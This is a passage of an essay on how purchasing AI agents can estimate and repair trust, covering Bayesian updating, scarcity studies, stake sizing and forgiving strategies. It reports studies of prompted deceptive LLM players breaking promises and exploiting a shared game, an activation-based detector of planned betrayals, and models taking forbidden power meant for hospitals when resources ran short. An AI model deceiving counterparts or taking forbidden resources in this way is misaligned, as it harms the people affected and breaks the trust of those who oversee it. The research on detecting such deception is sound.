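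Schweitzer and colleagues made trust easier to recover than it usually is in business. After every round, participants learned what their partner would have returned, even if they had kept their money. A buyer that stops ordering from a supplier doesn't learn how the supplier would have behaved.

People also react differently to early and late breaches. Lount, Zhong and colleagues (2008), in *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot*, had students play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a program that they took for another person. The program defected twice in succession at one of three points, or never, and then cooperated for 30 rounds. After 20 of those rounds, the experimenters announced that ten remained. The students cooperated in these last ten rounds as follows:

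| When the program defected | First experiment (138 students) | Second experiment (108 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 69% | 61% |
| Rounds 6 and 7 | 77% | 82% |
| Rounds 11 and 12 | 92% | 86% |
| Never | 88% | 83% |

An immediate breach did lasting damage, but a breach after ten good rounds did almost none. In the second experiment, Lount and colleagues traced this effect to the students' bad first impression. When they pooled both experiments, they also found that students who had suffered any breach cooperated less in the last round, when they had nothing more to gain from the partner's goodwill. The researchers take this as a sign that trust had not fully returned.

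An agent has good reason to react more strongly to a failure on the first order, because the supplier has no good record to set against it. It has less reason to hold that failure against the supplier 20 good rounds later. A buyer that copied the students would keep penalising a supplier for an accident on its first order long after the supplier had proved reliable. People don't always react more strongly to early defections, however. Lount and colleagues cite an experiment by Bottom and colleagues in which defections in rounds 15 and 16 provoked more negative emotion, and reduced cooperation more, than defections in rounds 5 and 6.

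### Working out the probable cause

An agent can treat the cause of a defection as something to estimate. Suppose that 5 percent of new counterparts are exploiters, who defect 80 percent of the time. The other 95 percent mean to cooperate but defect 10 percent of the time by error. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a counterpart is an exploiter after one defection is

(0.05 × 0.8)/(0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04/0.135,

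or about 30 percent. Most counterparts that defect once are still honest, because honest counterparts are so much more numerous. A second defection in a row raises the probability to about 77 percent.

The same calculation is simpler in odds. At the start, the odds of an exploiter are 1 to 19. Each defection multiplies them by 0.8/0.1, or 8, and each act of cooperation multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or 2/9. Two acts of cooperation therefore more than cancel one defection. The trust estimate is the average of the two rates of cooperation, 0.2 and 0.9, weighted by how likely each type is:

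| Record with a new counterpart | Probability of an exploiter | Trust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.87 |
| One cooperation | 1% | 0.89 |
| One defection | 30% | 0.69 |
| One defection, then one cooperation | 9% | 0.84 |
| Two defections | 77% | 0.36 |

With the 10-unit game's threshold of 0.67, this agent would trust a new supplier again after one failure but not after two.

The result depends heavily on figures the designer has to supply. If exploiters make up 1 percent of counterparts, one defection raises the probability that a supplier is an exploiter to only 7 percent, but if they make up 20 percent, it rises to 67 percent. If honest suppliers fail only 2 percent of the time, a single failure raises the original 5 percent to 68 percent. A buyer can estimate the honest failure rate from its long-standing suppliers. The share of exploiters is harder to estimate, because a buyer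 rarely finds out for certain why a supplier failed.

The jump from 30 to 77 percent is also correct only if honest failures are independent of one another. If the same broken lorry could hold up two orders, an honest supplier that has just failed might have a 50 percent chance of failing again. A second failure would then raise the probability that the supplier is an exploiter to only 40 percent. A shortage of cash can also make an honest supplier default several times in a row.

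Before blaming the supplier, the agent should check for its own side's errors. The missing parts may be in the buyer's warehouse under the wrong order number. The agent should also record its own previous move next to each outcome, so that it doesn't lower its opinion of a counterpart that was only retaliating. A counterpart that copies the agent's last move, with a 10 percent error rate, will defect 90 percent of the time after the agent has defected. An exploiter defects only 80 percent of the time, so a defection then is, if anything, weak evidence of honesty.

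For the supplier with eight deliveries and one failure, the calculation gives a probability of about 3 in a million that it is an exploiter. This is far too low to believe, because the model has only two types and its exploiters cheat at a steady rate from the first order. A supplier that delivers eight times in order to steal the ninth payment would have the same record, and so might an honest firm that had just changed hands. Designers should therefore reserve some probability for behaviour that the model leaves out.

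### When explanations and apologies are evidence

The supplier's agent has blamed a lorry. This explanation is evidence of honesty only to the extent that an honest supplier would be more likely than an exploiter to give it. Any supplier can blame a lorry, so the statement alone should barely change the 30 percent for a new supplier.

A checkable explanation is more useful. Suppose that 80 percent of honest suppliers could produce a repair invoice within a day, while 10 percent of exploiters could produce a convincing forgery. An invoice then multiplies the odds that the supplier is an exploiter by 0.1/0.8, or 1/8, which exactly cancels the effect of the defection and returns the probability to 5 percent. If no invoice arrives, the odds rise by a factor of 0.9/0.2 and the probability becomes 65 percent. Asking for the invoice takes almost no effort, and the agent learns something whether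 or not one arrives.

If the agent learns that the explanation was false, it should count the lie as separate evidence. An honest supplier might lose one delivery in ten, but it would seldom invent a breakdown. The participants in Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment reacted sensibly in this respect, since a partner that twice promises $12 and returns nothing almost certainly didn't do so by accident.

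An apology can count against the person who makes it. Schweitzer and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which people watched a job candidate respond to an accusation about an incorrect tax return. Apologizing produced more trust than denial when the candidate was accused of incompetence, but less when the accusation was dishonesty. A candidate who admits a mistake may do better next time, whereas one who admits dishonesty confirms what the employer feared. An agent should therefore look at what a counterpart admits and pay little attention to how sorry it sounds, especially since a language model can write a moving apology with almost no effort.

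An offer of a refund is harder to fake. A supplier that returns the 10 units gives up what an exploiter would have gained from the failure and makes good the buyer's loss. But a patient cheat might still refund a small order to win a large one. A supplier gives up nothing when it makes a promise, but the promise makes the next failure easier to interpret. A supplier that commits to a delivery date and misses it can't claim to have misunderstood the order.

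### Messages between language-model agents

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tested how much messages help when language models write them. Pairs of players, all running on Google's Gemma-3-12B, played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In every round, the software had a 10 percent chance of reversing each player's chosen move. The prompt included a warning that unintended actions could occur, but players saw only the opponent's final move and had to guess whether it was deliberate.

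Each player had one of three hidden personas. A neutral player tried to maximise its own payoff, a benevolent one was told not to deceive or take advantage of others, and a deceptive one was told to mislead for its own benefit. After choosing a move, a player could send one sentence, which the opponent read before the next round. Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran each pairing of personas 15 times with messages and 15 times without.

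They then measured, in bits, how much a message reduced uncertainty about the sender's next move, given the moves already visible. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Messages from benevolent players carried 0.50 bits, and those from neutral players carried 0.49. Messages from deceptive players carried only 0.02 bits, so they were practically useless for predicting that move. Deceptive players promised cooperation in 89 percent of the rounds where they defected and 75 percent of those where they cooperated.

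Benevolent players never broke a promise to cooperate, neutral players broke 1.1 percent of theirs and deceptive players broke 84 percent. These rates must refer to the moves that players chose, because the 10 percent noise would make even an honest player appear to break a tenth of its promises. An opponent would therefore see neutral players break about 11 percent of their promises and deceptive players about 77 percent. If 5 percent of counterparts were deceptive and the rest neutral, seeing one broken promise would raise the probability that a counterpart is deceptive from 5 to 27 percent. That is slightly less than the 30 percent for a silent defection in the earlier example, so noise makes liars considerably harder to detect.

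Messages did help honest players resume cooperation. A neutral player's probability of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 0.09 without messages to 0.22 with them. In one game without messages, one neutral player returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 each had decided that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected for the rest of the game. In a game with messages, two neutral players both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and from round 18 they mostly did. Even with messages, a neutral player kept defecting nearly four times out of five after mutual defection.

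Deceivers did badly in the two-player game because an opponent could stop cooperating with them. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also simulated a population in which the more successful personas became more common. In the version with messages, the deceptive personas died out.

The result was different in a game with four players. In each round, a player either harvested apples for itself or cleaned up waste that reduced everyone's harvest. The waste grew unless at least two players cleaned. Cleaning helped all four, so the others could not punish a deceiver without also hurting themselves. With messages, a lone deceiver among three benevolent players earned 7.13 a round instead of 3.76, while each of the others earned 1.38 instead of 2.14. Among three neutral players, the deceiver's earnings rose from 3.92 to 7.87. The deceiver had pledged to clean in 43 percent of the rounds in which it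 harvested, and the others cleaned more often than they did without messages.

This suggests that it is safer for the purchasing agent to act on a supplier's assurances when the buyer can withdraw its business if they prove false. In a shared arrangement, such as a warehouse that several firms maintain, a buyer may need to verify each firm's contribution before relying on that firm's promises.

The experiment tested only one small model, and the deceivers lied because they were prompted to. They also played crudely, defecting nearly all the time in the two-player game. A more capable exploiter could keep most of its promises and lie only in the rounds that mattered. A stronger model given the neutral prompt might also be less honest, since its only instruction would be to maximise its own payoff.

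### If intentions were visible

Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a program to detect planned betrayals from the words in a deceptive player's private reasoning, and it did no better than chance. A second program, which read the player's internal activations, made no errors in separating promises the player meant to keep from those it meant to break. But the player had meant to cooperate in only 25 of the 1,261 rounds in that test, so the perfect score rests on few honest cases. A buyer would also rarely have access to the activations of a supplier's model.

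*It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015) gives an idea of how much it would help to see a counterpart's intentions. People in the experiment played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one in eight choices was reversed. In some sessions, players saw both what their partner had done and what the partner had meant to do. When each act of cooperation gave the partner 1.5 times what it cost, people cooperated 60 percent of the time if they could see intentions and 32 percent if they could not. When the benefit was four times the cost, the figures were 75 and 59 percent. Players who could see intentions cooperated about as often as players in games without errors, or somewhat more often.

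When a partner's intention and final move differed, players responded to the intention in 82 percent of their next choices. The exceptions depended on how much there was to gain. With the smaller benefit, about 15 percent of players used a strategy that punished accidental defections as well as deliberate ones. With the larger benefit, about 19 percent used a strategy that overlooked an attempted defection if it accidentally came out as cooperation.

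The players could rely on this information because the experimenters supplied it, whereas a supplier's account of its own intentions has no independent source. Tracking data from an independent carrier would be closer to what the players had, since it could show that the parts left the factory on time.

### Keeping a bad judgement open to revision

Where accidents are common, any method will sometimes judge an honest counterpart to be dishonest, so it matters how easily the agent can change its mind. Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018) found in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* that people hold bad opinions of others less firmly than good ones. According to *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation*, participants in the experiments watched two people decide whether to accept money for giving painful electric shocks to someone else. One was much more willing than the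 other. Participants were less certain about the worse person's character and revised their predictions about that person faster.

*Modeling Morality in 3‐D* explains that the learning model that fitted these predictions updates a belief by adding the latest surprise multiplied by the current uncertainty. Greater uncertainty about the bad person therefore leads to larger revisions. Siegel and colleagues argue that this flexibility is useful because people make mistakes, and wrongly judging someone to be bad can damage a good relationship.

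The two-type calculation does the same. With a new counterpart, the first outcome moves the trust estimate to either 0.89 or 0.69, a difference of 0.20. After one defection, the next outcome moves it to either 0.84 or 0.36, a difference of 0.48. Outcomes have more influence at this point because the defection has made the agent less sure which type it is dealing with. In a plain beta count, each outcome has less influence than the last. After eight deliveries, the ninth outcome makes a difference of 0.09, and if the ninth is a failure, the tenth makes a difference of 0.08. An agent that uses the plain count will therefore be slow to trust an honest supplier again after an accident.

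The participants in Siegel and colleagues' experiments lost nothing by continuing to observe the bad person. A buyer that stops ordering from a new supplier after two failures in a row gives up the opportunity to learn more about it, even though the probability that the supplier is honest is still nearly one in four.

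## Allowing for scarcity

An agent sometimes has to turn down a counterpart that it believes is honest. If the purchasing agent has 12 units left and the manufacturer needs 8 of them for wages, the agent can't prepay 10 units to any supplier, however good its record. An observer couldn't tell this refusal from distrust. Research on people who are short of food or money has the same problem, because it mostly measures how much they risk and not why.

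### A trust game before and after the harvest

The most direct evidence comes from Singida, a poor farming region in Tanzania where many families run low on food before each harvest. In *Does Scarcity Reduce Cooperation?*, Agneman, Falco and colleagues (2020) had farmers play the trust game in early May, just before the main harvest, and in mid-July, after it. About seven in ten households had gone short of food in the month before the first round, compared with three in ten before the second.

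First movers received 4,000 shillings, roughly a day's minimum wage for farm work, and could invest all, half or none of it in seeds. The crop was worth three times the investment, and an anonymous second mover decided how to split it. The researchers collected 363 decisions from 310 first movers, 53 of whom played in both seasons.

First movers sent an average of 2,802 shillings before the harvest and 3,061 after it, a difference of about 9 percent. Among farmers who played twice, the difference was 583 shillings. Some of that gap may come from familiarity with the game, since everyone's second turn came after the harvest. When Agneman and colleagues left out the second turns, the difference was 219 shillings and significant only at the 10 percent level.

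Because a harvest changes more than the food supply, the researchers adjusted for savings, debts, workload, Ramadan, worry about Covid-19 and several other factors. The difference stayed between 212 and 301 shillings. It was larger among poorer farmers, who had gone hungry more often before the harvest. If the harvest affects trust only through food, the researchers' figures imply that going from no shortage to constant shortage would cut the average amount sent from 3,209 shillings to 2,105.

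Sending money was profitable on average. Second movers returned 2,922 shillings for an investment of 2,000 and 5,931 for an investment of 4,000. A farmer who kept everything instead of sending 4,000 gave up an expected gain of 1,931 shillings, nearly half a day's wage.

Agneman, Falco and colleagues (2022), in *The Material Basis for Cooperation*, suggest that people who dislike losses take fewer risks on others when they are close to subsistence. Suppose that in the 10-unit game, each unit a farmer loses before the harvest matters twice as much as each unit gained, because a loss means missing meals. Losing 10 units then counts as 20, and the trust threshold rises from 0.67 to 20/25, or 0.80. A farmer who puts the chance of an honest partner at 0.75 would keep the money in May, before the harvest, and send it in July, after the harvest, even though his estimate is the same in both months.

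Farmers might instead have expected hungry partners to return less. The researchers told half the first movers that their partner came from their own village and the rest that theirs came from another part of Tanzania. That expectation should have reduced the amounts sent within the village more, because farmers knew how short food was there. Food shortage actually reduced the amounts sent to outsiders more, but the difference was not significant, so this is only weak evidence against the idea.

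### Losing money and skipping breakfast

In the laboratory, having less money can have the opposite effect on trust. Bejarano, Gillet and Rodriguez-Lara ran a trust game with 201 pairs of students at an American university (*Trust and trustworthiness after negative random shocks*, 2021). Second movers always had 21 experimental dollars, worth 50 cents each. Some first movers also had 21. Others had only 7, either from the start or because they had just lost 14 on the roll of a die.

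| First mover's money | Average share sent | Average amount sent | Average share returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 from the start | 53% | 11.1 | 32% |
| 21, after a lucky roll | 40% | 8.4 | 33% |
| 7 from the start | 64% | 4.5 | 45% |
| 7, after an unlucky roll | 60% | 4.2 | 49% |

The poorer first movers sent a larger share of their money but a smaller amount. It made no significant difference whether they had started poor or had just lost money. Second movers also gave back a larger share to poorer partners, well above the third that a first mover needs to break even. Bejarano and colleagues think the poorer first movers anticipated this. If so, their greater trust was a sensible judgement about the second movers and had little to do with what they could afford to lose. These students received $7 just for turning up, so they were in a very different position from a hungry farmer.

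The lucky first movers sent less than those who had 21 all along. The researchers hadn't predicted this, and they speculate that people who had been lucky expected less generosity in return.

In *Does Short-Term Hunger Increase Trust and Trustworthiness in a High Trust Society?*, Rantapuska, Freese and colleagues (2017) asked 101 people in Finland to fast overnight, then gave about half of them breakfast and the rest only water. The hungry group sent an average of 2.56 out of 4 units to their partners, and the fed group sent 2.19. Hungry second movers returned 143 percent of what their partner had sent, compared with 110 percent for those who had eaten. Twenty percent of the hungry participants left their valuables in an unlocked room, compared with 4 percent of the fed participants.

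All of these differences point towards more trust and trustworthiness among the hungry participants. But there were only eight sessions, and everyone in a session got the same treatment. Once the researchers allowed for this, none of the differences was significant. Missing one breakfast is also a poor model of a month without enough food, because the participants knew a meal was coming.

In *Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour*, Civai, Elbaek and Capraro (2024) review the wider research, which is similarly mixed. They argue that scarcity draws attention to whatever is missing and makes careful thought harder. How people respond depends partly on whether helping others would get them what they lack. In a close community where everyone expects to need help eventually, scarcity can make people more lenient. Afghan farmers, for example, were less likely to punish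 unfair behaviour in the lean season than after the harvest.

A survey from the Covid-19 lockdown fits this account fairly well. In *How perceived scarcity predicted cooperation during early pandemic lockdown*, Civai, Caserotti and colleagues (2022) asked 900 people in Britain how much money or free time they would give up for the common good. People who missed social contact were more willing to cooperate, while those who missed their freedom were less willing to stay indoors to shorten the lockdown. Being short of money, groceries or healthcare was not related to cooperation. But the choices were hypothetical, and nobody had to trust a particular partner.

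The Tanzanian study deserves the most weight here because the need, the money and the decision to trust were all real. Its main result is still modest, a drop of about 9 percent.

### Whether scarcity makes people dishonest

A buyer might reasonably worry that a supplier in financial trouble will cheat. *Are people more honest than we think?* (Young, 2023) describes studies led by the psychologist Lau Lilleholt that tested whether scarcity makes people cheat. In the first, 1,219 British adults tried to work out a ten-letter word for a 50p bonus. Some had 18 guesses and others only 12. Before starting, they privately wrote down a number from one to eight, and they won five extra guesses if they reported that it matched one on the screen. Nobody could check an individual's answer, but an honest group should report a match about one time in eight.

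The people with 12 guesses had more reason to lie because they were much less likely to win the bonus, but they didn't report more matches. A second experiment, with 1,482 people, offered more guesses for bigger lies and got the same result. Asking people to think about a large unexpected bill didn't increase lying either. The team also found no sign of more cheating in poorer countries, using data on over 44,000 people in 47 countries.

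The researchers themselves had predicted more lying. The University of Copenhagen's *Are poorer people more dishonest?* also reports that most of the Danish adults in a final study wrongly believed people in poorer countries were more likely to be dishonest. An agent that learned about people from their writing could easily pick up the same belief.

Earlier research, including a meta-analysis by Christian Elbæk, had suggested that sudden scarcity leads to cheating. His three later studies did not point that way, according to *Christian T. Elbæk*, a profile by the Aarhus University Research Foundation. Using stronger methods, he found that sudden scarcity didn't make people more inclined to cheat. The largest study, with more than 50,000 people in 67 countries, looked at lasting scarcity and suggested that people who live with it attach more importance to moral principles. The main weakness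 of the Lilleholt experiments is that the temptation was small, and someone who won't lie for 50p might still lie to save a business.

### Belief and affordable exposure

"Trust falls under scarcity" can mean that the agent has reason to think the counterpart has become less likely to cooperate, or that the agent can now lose less and still carry on. An agent should keep separate figures for the chance of cooperation and the loss it can survive, because they change for different reasons and recover at different times.

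A counterpart's shortage should lower the agent's belief that it will deliver, mainly because it may be unable to. Suppose a purchasing agent estimates a 95 percent chance that a supplier intends to deliver and a 90 percent chance that it can. The trust estimate is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. If a steel shortage cuts the second figure to 60 percent, the estimate drops to 0.57 and the agent should stop paying in advance. The agent has no reason to think the supplier is less honest, so it can return to 0.86 when steel is available again, without waiting for the supplier to rebuild its record.

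An agent should account for its own shortage when it sets its exposure. An agent with 12 units that needs 8 to keep operating can stake at most 4, whether its trust estimate is 0.70 or 0.99. Even at 0.95, an agent that staked all its money on each of ten successive orders would have a 40 percent chance of losing everything at some point.

### How much to stake

Under the reserve rule, an agent subtracts what it needs from what it has and never stakes more than the remainder. It should count only money in hand, not payments it expects. If an agent that needs 8 units has already sent 3 of its 12 to one supplier and is waiting for the goods, it can send only 1 to another. The reserve should also last until the next income the agent can count on, which may be later than the next delivery.

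Staking the whole remainder is usually too much. If the agent stakes all 4 spare units and loses, it survives with 8 but can't trust anyone, even a supplier that never fails, until more money arrives. In a single round, an agent above the trust threshold maximizes its average payoff by staking everything spare. Over many rounds this changes, because each loss leaves less to stake.

Suppose a successful order returns one and a half times the stake, as in the 10-unit game, and a failure returns nothing. If the agent stakes a share f of its spare money each time, success multiplies that money by 1 + 0.5f and failure multiplies it by 1 − f. With a probability p of success, the long-run growth rate is

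p log(1 + 0.5f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

For p above 2/3, this is highest when f = 3p − 2. Gamblers and investors know this method of choosing a stake as the Kelly criterion. The share is zero at the trust threshold of 2/3 and rises to the whole of the spare money only when success is certain. The table applies it to an agent that needs 8 units, using the supplier's estimates before and after the missing ninth delivery and a third supplier below the threshold:

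| Money in hand | Maximum stake | Stake at 0.90 | Stake at 0.82 | Stake at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 8.4 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 12 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with 12 units would therefore cut its order from 2.8 units to 1.8 after the missed delivery. The formula treats the estimate as exact, so an agent that overrates a supplier will stake too much. A designer should probably use a somewhat smaller share than the formula gives. If the supplier accepts only orders of 10 units, the agent has to decline.

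### Recording why the agent refused

Suppose a supplier has made eight deliveries without a failure, and the agent estimates its reliability at 0.90. The agent then runs short of money and declines four orders in a row. If its software counts every uncompleted order as a failure, the estimate falls to 9/14, or 0.64. When the budget recovers, the agent refuses to pay in advance, even though the supplier has never failed to deliver.

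When an agent declines to prepay because it lacks the money, it learns nothing about the supplier, so both counts should stay as they were. The log should include the reason, such as "declined, over budget", and the estimate at the time. This matters especially when a language model reads the log, because four entries that say only "declined to prepay" look like a warning about the supplier.

The same care applies when the counterpart refuses. A supplier that turns down an order because it has no steel has taken no money and broken no promise, so the agent should not record a defection. It can still lower its estimate of what the supplier can deliver this month.

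### Agents short of money, time or computing power

AI agents don't go hungry, so there is no reason to expect the 9 percent drop seen in Tanzania to reappear in them. The reserve calculation still applies, though, and it works for deadlines and allowances of computing time as well as money. An agent that has 12 hours until a deadline and needs 8 to do a job alone can wait at most 4 hours for a counterpart that has promised to help.

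No trust-game experiment with language models seems to vary how much the sender can afford to lose. The few experiments that test these models under scarcity measure related behaviour, such as keeping agreements, giving resources away and breaking rules.

In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe et al., 2026), coding agents shared a single machine to run and test their programs. Each agent had its own deadline and a budget of credits to bid for machine time. Across eight models and more than 1,500 runs, agents sometimes gave up an immediate advantage to keep an earlier deal. One wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." This behaviour required memory that lasted from one task to the next, and it appeared mainly in recent frontier models. Some agents also formed coalitions that shut others out.

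So capable agents can cooperate when resources are scarce. Machine time was always scarce in this experiment, though, so we can't tell whether the agents would have cooperated more if it had been plentiful. The agents also had instructions to keep their remaining budgets and deadlines secret, so an agent couldn't easily tell whether a rival refused a deal because it was unwilling or because it had run out of credits.

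*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) describes a simulation in which five small models spent energy whenever they wrote text, earned it by answering questions correctly, and shut down if they ran out. They could also donate energy to one another. When the researchers told each model to maximise its own energy, none donated. When the goal was to maximise the group's total, one small model spent 29 percent of its actions on donations and shut down in two of the five runs. Most donations went to the two largest models, which earned less than half the energy they used. With half as many questions available, the same small model donated slightly less often but shut down in three of the five runs. A rule requiring it to keep some energy in reserve would have prevented these shutdowns.

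Older models had a similar problem in repeated games where a low payoff could end the run. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested models against opponents that always cooperated and opponents that always defected. In the plain version, GPT-4o cooperated 20 percent of the time and stayed above the survival minimum in every round that put it at risk. When the game involved a moral issue, such as honouring a contract, it cooperated 68 percent of the time but stayed above the minimum in only 54 percent of those rounds. Cooperating may have been right in some of these stories, but an agent that spends a company's money needs to recognise when the company can't afford for it to cooperate.

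Language models may also differ from people in how scarcity affects their honesty. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) gave groups of four identical agents a shared battery and access to a forbidden power supply that served hospitals and homes. In five of the 11 models tested, resource levels significantly changed how often agents took the forbidden power. Qwen-2.5-72B took it 19.7 times per run when power was plentiful and 31.3 times when it was scarce. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never took it, even when its survival was at stake. Agents hardly ever shared power at any resource level. All these models are now out of date, and taking forbidden power isn't the same as cheating a trading partner. Still, a buyer dealing with a program shouldn't assume that it will stay as honest under scarcity as the people in Lilleholt's experiments.

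The wording of a prompt could also affect how an agent responds to scarcity. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) compared choices described as gains with the same choices described as losses. Without further information, all six models chose the safe option less often under loss wording, by between 27 and 79 percentage points. More information nearly closed the gap for GPT-4.1 but not for GPT-4o-mini. In auctions, *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) found that gain wording had a small and inconsistent effect, while loss wording made models underbid more. If the shift away from safe options carries over to purchasing, a prompt that emphasizes how much money the agent has lost could make it take risks when it should be careful. Ordinary code should therefore calculate the maximum stake and block any payment above it.

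An agent's budget also differs from a farmer's food supply because its owner can often change it. A manufacturer might give an agent 12 units for the month when it could easily afford to lose 50. The agent would refuse profitable orders to protect a reserve the manufacturer doesn't need. The agent should be able to ask for more money when a trusted supplier offers a good deal that exceeds its limit. The manufacturer has to add up the amounts all its agents have at risk, because three agents that each prepay 4 units to the same supplier put 12 units at risk.

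## Responding to a defection

A purchasing agent uses a trust estimate to predict what a supplier will do next, but the agent's response to a missed delivery can change what the supplier does. After eight deliveries and one failure, the plain count gives a trust estimate of 0.82. At that estimate, paying in advance for the tenth order returns 12.3 units on average, compared with 10 for refusing, so an agent that considers only the next order pays. But a supplier that can miss a delivery without losing any business has less reason to prevent the next failure.

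The agent may therefore be better off refusing the tenth order, even though it still thinks the supplier is honest. Refusing loses it 2.3 units on average, while a missed delivery leaves it 15 units worse off than a successful one. Refusing is worthwhile if it has at least a 15 percent chance of preventing a later failure. That is plausible if the supplier sent the parts to a more insistent customer, but much less so if a lorry broke down. If the agent believes the supplier is a cheat, deterrence hardly matters, because the agent should stop paying in advance to protect itself.

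Most research on how to retaliate uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, often with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 described earlier. The difficulty is noise, meaning that players sometimes defect by mistake or misread cooperation as defection.

### Permanent retaliation and tit-for-tat

The harshest response is to defect for good after the first defection. This is the strongest deterrent available when players make no errors, but it soon destroys the relationship when they do. If each player has a 10 percent chance in each round of doing the opposite of what it intends, two players who use this rule have only a 12 percent chance of cooperating through ten rounds. With a 1 percent error rate, they have a 37 percent chance of cooperating through 50 rounds.

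A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the counterpart's previous move. Tit-for-tat won a famous computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held in 1980, in which moves always came out as intended. Here is what happens when two such players, A and B, meet and A defects by mistake in round 3:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
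| A | cooperates | cooperates | defects (error) | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| B | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

B punishes the error in round 4, A punishes B's punishment in round 5, and so on. Each player now alternates between getting 5 and 0, which averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. Only another error can break the pattern. If the player whose turn it is to retaliate cooperates by mistake, cooperation resumes. If the other player defects by mistake, both keep defecting and get 1 each until another error occurs.

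Over a long game, the four possible outcomes become equally common, so each player's average falls towards (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4, or 2.25. Rarer errors delay this decline but don't prevent it. At a 1 percent error rate, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average.

### How much to forgive

A player can stop such a feud in two ways. Leniency means not retaliating against a first defection, and forgiveness means returning to cooperation after retaliating. Generous tit-for-tat provides both, because the player always cooperates after the counterpart cooperates and cooperates with probability q after any defection.

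If q is too high, defecting becomes profitable. Let T be the payoff for defecting alone (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating alone (0; this is not the safe payoff in the trust threshold). The highest safe value of q is the smaller of two numbers:

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

Two limits determine q, the probability with which a player can forgive a defection. The first comes from a counterpart that defects once and then goes back to cooperating. It gains T − R, or 2 points, from the defection, and loses R − S, or 3 points, if the player retaliates in the next round, which happens with probability 1 − q. The gain equals the expected loss when q is 1/3. The second limit comes from a counterpart that always defects. It gets 5 points when the player forgives and 1 when the player retaliates, so when q is 1/2 it averages 3, the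 same as for mutual cooperation. The smaller limit is 1/3, so the player can forgive up to one defection in three.

A constant defector then earns 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 1, or about 2.33 points a round. It would get 3 by cooperating, so this limited forgiveness gives counterparts no reason to always defect. Against a constant defector, the worst possible counterpart, the forgiving player earns about 0.67 points a round, a third of a point less than a player that never forgave.

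A designer should stay a little below the limit. At exactly 1/3, a counterpart that defects in every other round averages 3 points, the same as a steady cooperator, but the player's average drops to 2.17. The limit is also lower if the relationship may end soon. When the probability of another round is δ, the first number becomes 1 − 2/(3δ). This gives 0.26 for δ = 0.9 and zero for δ = 2/3, which means the player should never forgive.

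The payoffs in the 10-unit game are less favourable. A supplier that keeps a payment gains 15 units and loses 15 for each order the agent then refuses. A single refusal can at best cancel the gain, so the agent cannot forgive any failures without making theft profitable. If the agent refuses two orders and δ is 0.9, the supplier loses 15 × (0.9 + 0.81), or about 25.7 units, and the agent can forgive up to 41 percent of failures.

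The agent can use evidence to choose which failures to forgive. In the earlier example, an agent that forgives whenever it receives a convincing repair invoice will forgive 80 percent of honest failures and only 10 percent of thefts, which is well inside the limit. It needs to forgive at random only when it can't find out what went wrong.

### Contrition, switching and a running balance

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares three ways of coping with noise, including generosity and contrition. A contrite player that has defected by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating. In the example above, a contrite A would cooperate in round 5 because B's retaliation was justified, and the feud would end after two rounds.

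"How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma" (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise. When the others had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even faster. Contrition depends on the counterpart in this way because a contrite player repairs only its own errors. If a counterpart using plain tit-for-tat defects by mistake, the contrite player retaliates, the counterpart copies the retaliation, and the two keep retaliating in turn. Contrition also requires a player to know that it was at fault. If a supplier's parts arrive but the buyer's warehouse books them under the wrong number, neither side thinks it is at fault.

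The third approach is win-stay lose-shift, which Wu and Axelrod call Pavlov. A player repeats its last move if it earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1. After A's mistaken defection, A has earned 5 and defects again, while B has earned 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation. But the player also switches back to cooperation after every other round of mutual defection, even with someone who never cooperates. A constant defector therefore alternates between 5 and 1 points, an average of 3, and would gain nothing by starting to cooperate.

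*Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proposes a strategy in which a player keeps a running count of both sides' defections and cooperates as long as the counterpart's lead is no greater than a fixed tolerance. With a tolerance of 2, the player retaliates only when the counterpart is three defections ahead. The retaliation also counts as a defection, so it brings the lead back to two, and the player offers cooperation again. Li and colleagues prove that both players end up with the same long-run average payoff, whatever the counterpart does.

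The first two columns of the table give the long-run average when both players use the same strategy and errors reverse 1 or 10 percent of moves. The last two columns show what happens when a player using that strategy meets a constant defector and there are no errors. The figures follow from the definitions, and those for cumulative reciprocity under noise come from Li and colleagues' formula.

| Strategy | Both use it, 1% errors | Both use it, 10% errors | Constant defector earns | Player earns against defector |
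|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | 1.03 | 1.29 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.60 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | 2.97 | 2.74 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
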